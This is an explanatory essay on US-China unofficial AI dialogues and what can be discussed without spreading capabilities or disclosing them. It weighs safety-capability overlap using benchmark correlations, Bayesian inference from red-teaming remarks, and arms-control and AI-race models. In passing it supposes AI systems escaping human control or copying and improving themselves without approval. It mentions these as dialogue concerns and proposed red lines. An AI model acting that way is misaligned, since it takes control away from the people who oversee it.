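# Which AI risks can be discussed in unofficial (Track II) dialogues, and how to handle sensitive information

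## What unofficial dialogues on AI risk are and who takes part

Track II diplomacy is unofficial contact between private individuals from different countries on matters that concern their governments. The participants are mostly researchers, former officials and retired military officers, joined by company staff when the subject is a technology that companies build. They cannot commit a government to anything. Official talks between governments are called Track I. Track 1.5 meetings are unofficial, but some serving officials attend.

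Unofficial dialogues go back decades. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit that runs several of them, has worked on exchanges since 1972, when it co-hosted the Chinese table tennis team's visit to the United States. Think tanks and universities now run a sprawling network of such meetings, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to climate change, according to KPBS's September 2026 radio report *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. AI is a fairly recent topic. Most of the attention goes to meetings between Americans and Chinese. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives two reasons for this: the two countries are among the leaders in AI development, and their relations are bad enough that any cooperation takes extra work.

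These dialogues cover AI risks that cross borders. Someone might use an AI system to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. A military system might misread a situation and start an unintended conflict. Operators might lose control of a system. A few terms come up often in these discussions. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing the model. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific task, often a dangerous one such as breaking into a protected network. Dual-use describes anything with both civilian and military uses, or more broadly, both good and harmful ones. Guest and Williams give the example of writing sophisticated computer code, which is useful for both ordinary software and cyberattacks.

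### How an idea gets from a meeting to a government

The clearest account of how Track II meetings can feed into official negotiations concerns US-China military talks rather than AI. China broke off direct talks between the two militaries after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran was then the top China official on the National Security Council, the White House's foreign policy staff. She told KPBS that the American side used Track II meetings to float ideas about the level at which the militaries might resume talks and what they might discuss. Officials then took the results back into formal channels and negotiated there. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the military talks at their 2023 summit in Woodside, California.

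It is also not entirely clear which label fits this case. A serving official was using private meetings as a trial run, whereas unofficial dialogues are often pictured as independent experts exploring ideas and hoping that someone in government reads the report.

Unofficial dialogues work as trial runs because governments can disown them. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the longest-running American-Chinese dialogue on AI, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that participants explore where policies might overlap, and governments can then adopt some of what they find or walk away. He also said that officials rely on outsiders because they do not have time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every element of a problem. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology who attended several Track II meetings on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of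 2026, told KPBS that people speak more openly when they do not need to reach a consensus that would become public.

Some of the work is slower and duller, such as agreeing on vocabulary. American and Chinese experts can argue for a day about "autonomous weapons" before they notice that they mean different machines. A shared glossary does not settle disputes, but it prevents this kind of misunderstanding, and officials can use it later without adopting anyone's policy.

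Participants also carry ideas into government. American experts move in and out of government as administrations change, and those who have spent years talking with the same Chinese counterparts bring that experience with them. It is hard to say how often this has mattered for AI. The careers that are easy to trace mostly go from government to outside organizations. Beran left government and is now the incoming president of the National Committee, and Ryan Hass, who hosts the Brookings podcast, helped to run an earlier state visit by Xi before moving to a think tank.

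Unofficial dialogues also keep discussion going when official talks stop, as the official talks on AI did for two years after May 2024. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a dialogue on economics and AI run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thinks such meetings can "buy time" and prepare the ground for new engagements. But Kennedy also told KPBS that they need some government support on both sides to work, and that they cannot fill a vacuum of leadership. Some participants find the Trump administration less engaged with the dialogues than its predecessors were. This limits what the dialogues can achieve, because even a well-discussed proposal has no effect if no official wants to hear about it.

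### The main AI dialogues

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI in national security since October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written in spring 2024, describes its history. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the dialogue, and teams of experts on national security technology met in neutral countries. They continued through a change of US president and a pandemic. The best-known figures on the Chinese side are Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded CISS, and Xiao Qian, its deputy director, who shared the stage with Edelman in Geneva in 2026.

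The two teams discussed military AI and reached fairly general conclusions. They agreed that weapons using AI should be under "appropriate human oversight or control" and should comply with international law, in particular the rules that forces must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also reached a common understanding that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

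The most concrete product is the glossary. At the ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams worked through six terms, including "autonomy and automation", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". For each term, they compared definitions already published by the relevant agencies of each government, without trying to write a joint one. This approach has an attraction for anyone worried about leaks, because the source material was already public. CISS has also published an interim report on the dialogue.

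The participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are mainly senior computer scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, along with some governance experts. Their main concern is that very capable AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because they escape human control. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises the meetings. The first took place in England in October 2023, and later ones were held in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

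IDAIS publishes short consensus statements with named signatories, while Brookings and CISS have mostly worked quietly. The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. A few company figures signed it, which Guest and Williams noted because they knew of far fewer public warnings about catastrophic risk from the heads of Chinese AI companies than from their American counterparts. Company people know the most about frontier models, so more sensitive information could leak from a meeting when they attend.

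These two dialogues are the most prominent, but there are many others. *The State of China-Western Track 1.5 and 2 Dialogues on AI*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, surveys the wider set of unofficial meetings between China and Western countries. Any count of them is probably too low, since outsiders can only include meetings that somebody has mentioned in public.

### Did these talks prepare the 2024 nuclear statement?

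In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Track II participants regard this as their best result. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who has taken part in dialogues on military AI, told KPBS that the statement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". If he is right, this is a strong argument for accepting some risk of leaks.

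The evidence that the dialogue influenced the presidents is testimony from its participants, who have a stake in the answer. Their testimony still has some value. The Brookings article recorded the two teams' common understanding on nuclear weapons some months before the presidents reached theirs, so the participants did not invent the similarity afterwards. But the article cannot establish that the idea passed from the dialogue to the presidents.

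The aisafetychina newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* instead traces the statement to the official talks of May 2024, without mentioning Track II. The United States had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it needed no outside persuasion on the principle. The hard part was getting China to state it jointly. Years of unofficial discussion may well have made that easier, and the official talks may then have produced the statement, in which case both explanations are right. Even so, "only possible" seems too strong. Testimony from the officials who drafted the statement, especially the Chinese ones, would be much more useful evidence than another Track II veteran's recollection.

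Sun Chenghao of CISS, one of the participants, proposed in May 2026 that the two countries build on the commitment by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out more detailed procedures for assessing risk. Sun argued that a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

### The official talks

Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI in November 2023, but the delegations met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. They exchanged views on technical risks and global governance, and China objected to US restrictions on its AI sector, according to a Radio China report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*). Hass, speaking on the Brookings podcast, called the meeting "shambolic". The diplomats had not prepared properly, and the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the meeting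 would achieve.

Contact resumed two years later, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed at the Beijing summit of 13–15 May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. China's foreign ministry confirmed this but did not describe the agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. One reason for the new urgency was Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had withheld from public release so that hackers could not exploit it.

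The first conversation took place in September 2026, inside trade negotiations between the US and China. China's commerce ministry announced it as the first dialogue on AI under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, with the next round due in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name also used in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing called the November meeting the "next" round, while the US administration described it as the inaugural one, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

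The incident channel may be a second case of an unofficial idea becoming official. In an essay in May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of CISS called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and urged narrow steps instead, including a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also called for incident reporting, in an essay that aisafetychina summarised together with Xiao's. Four months later the governments agreed to a channel. But hotlines between nuclear powers are an old idea, and officials could easily have thought of one themselves.

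Treasury Secretary Bessent described the plans in a speech to the National Committee on 10 November. In the prepared remarks, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. Bessent repeated that the governments had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents but, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted, he did not say whether it was working yet.

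The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but did not say what these would be or when they would be negotiated, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

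Bessent went further and told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He said at one point in the interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that "no major military operation" should start without a human, which is a much weaker promise. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both statements. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, so neither version can be checked against an official text.

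The other event was the dialogue itself. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round and were preparing for it within the trade mechanism. It named Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent as the chairs of the September session. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still listed the round for that month. It is unclear whether the delegations met on the 27th, since the press had reported neither an outcome nor a postponement as of 5 December. The safest reading is that the official channel formally exists and has produced one session and some spoken understandings, but has not yet taken over the work of unofficial meetings.

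### The question Guest and Williams asked

Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams published their brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on 2 May 2024, shortly before the Geneva talks. The brief addresses the question in its subtitle, "What can be discussed in dialogues about advanced AI risks without leaking sensitive information?"

Guest and Williams considered two kinds of leak. The first is proliferation, the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. A researcher who explains a safety technique in detail may also be explaining how to make a model more useful. The second is unintended capability disclosure, in which a participant reveals, against a government's wishes, how capable that country's AI systems are. Companies can also worry about their own staff disclosing capabilities. Guest and Williams then looked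 for topics that would be valuable to discuss and unlikely to cause either harm, and produced a fairly long list, mostly about governance. They focused on American-Chinese Track II meetings but expected much of the analysis to apply to Track 1.5 and to other groups of countries.

Guest and Williams considered only leaks that come from the topics on the agenda. They did not try to decide how much weight a government should give to avoiding leaks when the same conversation might prevent an accident, a trade-off that governments cannot avoid on some of the most useful subjects. They also acknowledged that some US policymakers complain that Washington has to make concessions to China just to get a dialogue. Their argument does not address this objection, and a reader who shares it could accept every topic on the list and still oppose the meetings.

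Guest and Williams deliberately left out espionage, their largest omission, and said they would welcome analysis of how much it matters and what could be done about it. Attending a meeting can make a participant an easier target for spies, whatever the agenda. A company researcher who travels abroad with a work laptop, or befriends someone at dinner who secretly reports to an intelligence service, could expose far more information than any panel discussion would.

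## Proliferation: when talk about safety makes a rival's AI more capable

A participant can also do damage by giving an honest, well-meant explanation, even with no spy in the room. Proliferation, as Guest and Williams define it, would usually happen this way at a meeting. The participant gives away know-how, such as a training method, a way of preparing data, or just the fact that a certain approach works.

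Rivals can also gain capability outside dialogues. They can steal a model's weights without learning how its developer made it, or buy advanced chips, which provide computing power but not the methods for using it. With an account and some money, they can also send a competitor's model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. Cancelling every dialogue between the two countries would stop none of this. Still, the boundary between these routes and proliferation through dialogue is a bit blurry. Guest and Williams treat chip export controls and the protection of weights as efforts against proliferation, and a participant who describes in detail how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them.

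Guest and Williams worry about proliferation for several reasons. A rival might turn a better system into a weapon or use it to compete economically. A narrower lead might push both sides to hurry and cut corners on safety. And the more groups know how to build powerful systems, the more likely one of them is to be careless, even if all of them are friendly.

### How a safety technique makes a model more useful

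The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A company first trains a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This model is awkward to use. It may respond to a question with a list of further questions, because questions often come in lists. So the company has the model write several answers to the same prompt and asks people which one is better. It uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. It then adjusts the original model by trial and error until the reward model gives its answers high scores.

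This method helps with safety because it lets developers steer a model towards good behaviour, which most people can recognise but nobody can write down as a formula. But the people comparing answers also prefer ones that are correct, clear and to the point. The same procedure that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests also trains it to follow ordinary instructions, which makes it more useful to paying customers and to armies. Researchers call this side effect a capability externality, meaning a gain in general usefulness that comes with a safety technique.

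Guest and Williams distinguish, roughly, between making a system easier to steer and making it fundamentally more capable. Human feedback may do only the first, making existing abilities easier to use without adding new ones. For a government worried about a rival, the difference is small, because a model that could find flaws in software but keeps wandering off the task is of little use as a cyberweapon until somebody fixes the wandering.

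Guest and Williams's example of a safety field adding to capability in the fuller sense is interpretability, the study of how models work inside. They write that it seems to have contributed to longer context lengths (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and they cite work on Hyena, a model design for handling long texts. The link is plausible, because a researcher who works out how a model looks up something from many pages earlier also learns what a design that uses less compute would need to be able to do. This case is more awkward than human feedback because interpretability researchers mostly want to inspect models, and one describing a result at a meeting would have little reason to think about context length. But the claim is a tentative one in a footnote, and a single example cannot establish how often this happens. Some safety techniques make a system less capable.

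### The argument against sharing

A capability externality is not enough to justify secrecy. Someone who wants to keep a particular technique from a rival has to establish four things:

1. The rival does not have the information.
2. The information would raise the rival's offensive or dual-use capabilities.
3. The rival would not soon find it out anyway.
4. The harm from the added capability would be greater than the gain in safety.

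All four have to hold, and each of them is a matter of degree.

Often the rival already has the information. The basic method for training AI with human feedback has been in the open literature since 2017, so explaining it to a Chinese computer scientist today gives away nothing. For the same reason, Guest and Williams presume that discussing newly published research has little effect on proliferation. The two research communities are also closely connected. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

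Knowledge also flows from China to the United States. Bucknall and colleagues note that a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks in 2015, which greatly advanced the field.

Published papers leave a lot out, though. Engineers learn by practice how to keep a large training run stable or when to distrust a promising result. Most of this tacit knowledge takes weeks of working side by side to pass on, which a two-day meeting does not allow. But a participant can say "we tried that and dropped it" in seconds, and this can save a competitor a great deal of money because the literature contains far more ideas than anyone can afford to try at full scale. A session on published papers is therefore fairly safe as long as participants from companies do not comment on how well the ideas work.

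### Measuring how far safety and capability overlap

Whether a piece of safety knowledge would make a rival's systems more capable is partly an empirical matter. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure something close to it. They took 26 chat models, Llama 3 and Mixtral among them, and collected their scores on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the tests, PC₁, along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model *i* is its row multiplied by those weights:

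capabilities score*ᵢ* = (B · PC₁)*ᵢ*

This single component accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on a safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation ranges from 100%, when the rankings are identical, to −100%, when one is the reverse of the other and more capable models score worse on the safety benchmark.

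| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Holds a conversation in the way people prefer | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives the answer that users vote for | 62.1% |
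| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Of these benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are the closest to what human feedback trains for, and their results closely resemble those of general ability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability.

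These figures compare finished models, so they show that more capable models score higher on certain safety tests, but not how adding a given safety technique changes a model's abilities. A government deciding about a dialogue would want to know the latter, which would require training the same model with and without the technique and comparing the two. A high correlation is better read as a warning. If developers can raise a safety score just by building a stronger model, some of the work they present as safety research is probably capability research. Ren and colleagues make this criticism of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors.

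A low correlation is only mildly reassuring. Ren and colleagues give no figures for interpretability because they left out areas without established benchmarks. The models they tested are also old by the standards of this field, and they recommended repeating the measurements as training techniques change.

The finding I would expect to matter most at a planning meeting has to do with calibration, and it needs a short explanation.

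A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration in language models. The root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy, while the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5%, because it also includes a term that shrinks as a model gets more accurate. A researcher who reports progress on calibration using the Brier score might therefore simply have a more capable model.

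Ren and colleagues found that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would turn out like this. This is a problem for anyone drawing up an agenda, because Guest and Williams, like most people who sort research areas into safe and risky ones, rely mainly on such arguments.

### How long a secret lasts

The harm from sharing a technique depends on how much time it saves a rival. Explaining it to Chinese developers does little harm if they would find it within two months anyway, but may do a lot if they would need two years. Sharing is not necessarily safer when the gap between the countries is small, though, because a close rival can use a new technique at once, while a distant one may lack the chips or the surrounding methods to do anything with it.

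Outsiders cannot measure the gap well either. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have internal models stronger than the ones they release. Comparing public American and Chinese models therefore leaves out each side's strongest ones.

How much a disclosure helps a competitor also depends on the pace of research. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a technique that saves a competitor six months gives it as much progress as about eleven months used to bring (nine to seventeen across the interval). This assumes that the competitor is moving as fast as Anthropic, which may be wrong. Competitors could also rediscover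 secret techniques sooner, because METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, and AI that helps the leader's researchers find a technique can help a follower's researchers find it again.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Those estimates come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also illustrates how hard it is to discuss risk without passing on know-how. METR worked on Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and training efficiency figures, and interviewed about fifteen key staff. In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

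METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic kept the main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that some redactions were hard to even describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to leave out.

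METR wanted to know how quickly the risks were growing, which is a safety question. But to explain why progress had sped up, it had to describe what was working, and a competitor could copy that. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that removing them makes it harder for others to check METR's work.

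It is fair to ask how far to believe this, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a redaction that protects the world from a faster race can also protect a company from its competitors. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, gives some reason for caution. METR had seen a private version of the company's August report and agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it also found that the public report understated how much development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

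In an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts, an Anthropic researcher could repeat the published estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed, and could discuss how governments should respond. The counterparts would probably then ask what caused the doubling, and the researcher could not go beyond the published answer.

### Advancing the field or helping a rival catch up

Even a technique that is secret, useful and hard to rediscover might be worth sharing if it prevents a disaster. An accident with a rival's AI system could harm people everywhere, so each country has an interest in the safety of the other's systems. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could share techniques that reliably keep an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval, if doing so lowers the overall risk and reveals no sensitive information.

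How bad the capability side effect is depends on who is objecting. Bucknall and colleagues separate the risk of advancing AI capabilities worldwide from the risk of advancing a rival's capabilities relative to one's own. If American and Chinese researchers jointly invent a better training method, AI becomes more powerful, but the gap between the two countries may not change. If an American explains a method that American companies already use, the most advanced systems don't improve, but China gets closer to matching them. A government that mainly wants to keep its lead will object more to the explanation, while someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast will object to the invention and might oppose the research even if one country did it alone. Unofficial dialogues mostly involve explanation, so the concern is usually that a rival will catch up. McCandlish's defence of the redactions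 appeals to both concerns, since a roadmap would help competitors catch up and also speed up the field.

The safety gain depends on whether the rival would actually use the technique. Companies adopt human feedback without being persuaded because it improves their products. A technique that doesn't make AI more capable is safer to explain, but adopting it takes resources without improving the product, so explaining it may achieve nothing unless the listeners have another reason to adopt it. Choosing which techniques to discuss is therefore harder than finding ones that don't add capabilities.

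Unpublished improvements to human feedback are about the hardest case. A rival probably lacks them and would quickly use them, making its AI both safer and more capable. Guest and Williams left this trade-off open. Until someone settles it, a company has good reason to keep its own refinements out of the meeting and let its researchers discuss the published method freely.

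## Unintended capability disclosure: what a remark or an agenda reveals

A participant can reveal how good a lab's models are without disclosing any training methods. Guest and Williams call this unintended capability disclosure when it happens against a government's wishes. A rival can't build a model from such information, but can use it to plan. For example, a government that hears of an American model able to break into hospital networks learns that its own hospitals need better defences, though not how to train such a model.

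Company staff know things that outsiders cannot look up. For example, public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that requires direct evidence from inside the companies, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

Guest and Williams think disclosure at a meeting would mostly happen in one of two ways. A participant may reveal a capability on purpose to build trust. For example, an engineer might mention what an unreleased model did last month, hoping that the other side will share something similar. This still counts as unintended because the engineer's government did not intend it. Or a participant may reveal a capability by accident while talking about something else. For example, it is hard to discuss which research areas companies are investing in without hinting at what they can already do.

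The definition excludes information that a government chooses to release or does not mind releasing, but the other side may not be able to tell when this is the case. American officials have floated ideas through Track II meetings before, so a Chinese participant who hears a former official let something slip may reasonably wonder whether someone in Washington wanted it disclosed.

### How a listener infers a capability

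Guest and Williams give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. If a participant reveals that a developer has started red teaming for a particular dangerous ability, other participants may conclude that the developer's models could plausibly have that ability.

Some invented numbers show how strong this kind of clue can be. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's model can help design a pathogen. Labs whose models have this ability test for it 80% of the time, and labs whose models lack it test for it 20% of the time. Of 100 such labs, 20 have the ability and 16 of those test for it. The other 80 lack it, and 16 of those test too. When the listener hears that the lab is testing, it could be any of these 32 labs, and half of them have the ability:

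P(ability | test) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 50%

One remark about a safety procedure raised the estimate from 20% to 50%. A remark that the lab does not test would have lowered it to about 6%, and a government might also prefer to keep that quiet.

If every lab always tests, news of a test leaves the estimate at 20%, because labs with and without the ability are equally likely to test. Testing doesn't have to be universal to help. If labs without the ability tested 60% of the time, news of a test would raise the estimate only to 25%. Labs with weaker models would, however, pay for tests that find nothing. Even if every lab tests, a participant who describes what the lab changed after seeing the results gives listeners a new clue.

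An agenda can also reveal capabilities. Guest and Williams warn that if some participants insist that regulating AI-designed bioweapons is the priority, others may assume that AI has got better at designing them. A sudden tightening of precautions is another clue. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic listed measures it would take for more dangerous models, such as stronger security around the weights and controls on internal use. Outsiders might never notice such measures unless somebody mentioned them.

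These inferences are often wrong. In the invented example, a listener who concludes from the remark that the lab has the ability will be mistaken half the time. Inferences from written disclosures have the same problem. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included an unreleased model, "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers, against 54.8% and 50.3% for two other models. In the newsletter commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi suggests several good reasons for holding it back. The model might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help other developers go faster. Each explanation would mean something very different to a foreign government, and the score does not show which is right.

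### What a rival could do with the knowledge

Guest and Williams describe three harms to national security. First, rivals can adapt. If they know that a country is ahead in AI-enabled cyber defence, they can invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in ways that don't involve computers. Second, rivals can target a weakness, such as unreliable AI systems in critical infrastructure. Third, a rival that knows what it faces may take bolder hostile actions, because it no longer has to allow for surprises.

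A government that learns its opponent's true capabilities will feel freer to act if it had overrated them, but should become more careful if it had underrated them. The risk that a disclosure helps an attacker choose targets is more consistent, because knowing a specific weakness is useful whatever the attacker believed before.

Known capabilities can keep the peace, which is a reason to let governments disclose more but only a weak reason to be relaxed about leaks. States sometimes demonstrate a weapon to deter rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests in 1952 and 1953. Guest and Williams accept that deliberate disclosure has stabilised relations in some historical cases, and that arms control can reduce the fear of a surprise attack. But in these cases governments chose what to show and when, and under arms control agreements they usually got something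 in return. A leak at a conference gives the government neither that choice nor anything in return.

Even governments that want to disclose one thing find it hard to do so without revealing others. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat this as the main obstacle to arms control. In their formal model, one state may arm and another wants to check that it is not doing so. Any agreement requires monitoring that is good enough to catch cheating but does not expose so much else that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

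The transparency requirement sets a minimum for the probability that monitoring detects cheating, and the security requirement sets a maximum. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side needs a 70% chance of catching a violation, but any inspection with a better than 50% chance would reveal where the other side's air defences are. Then no such agreement will work, even if both sides sincerely want one.

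Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the monitoring as strict as necessary. In their model, agreement fails because monitoring would also expose other secrets located alongside the thing being monitored.

The paper's historical cases fit its argument fairly well. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections in the 1990s, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. In the same period, the great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

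AI looks like a hard case by these standards. Coe and Vaynman expect that inspections must be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to deploy or similar to something civilian, and they contrast warships with cyber weapons. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may look just like one that trains a customer service assistant, and the same machines hold commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want an agreement to restrict valuable civilian uses.

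Track II participants face a smaller version of the same problem, even though they do not inspect anything. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring and note that these reports may unintentionally let others infer what a state has left out. A participant who explains in detail how a lab could prove that it is following a rule will probably have to describe the lab.

### Would knowing more make the race more dangerous?

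Learning that a rival is close behind could also push a lab to cut corners on safety. Two formal models show when it would.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

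A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own; or each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

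| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When everyone knows everyone else's capabilities, the leader's safety level *s* depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 leads it to take so few precautions that the probability of disaster is 80%. A lead of 1 or more removes the danger, so the risk comes from close races.

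When teams know only their own capability, strong teams can be careful, while weak ones take risks. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes unlikely as the range of capabilities widens. This is why making capabilities public is so much worse in the table's second row.

In the bottom row, where enmity is moderate and capability matters little compared with willingness to take risks, the race is safer when every team knows everything than when each team knows only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception, but people often omit it when they cite the model to claim that information is dangerous. A government could not arrange the model's safest case, in which labs do not know how good even their own systems are, and few people would want it to.

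Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this set-up for two states but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so they gave the weaker side a chance. If the two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, again capability minus safety, then

P(state 1 wins) = exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

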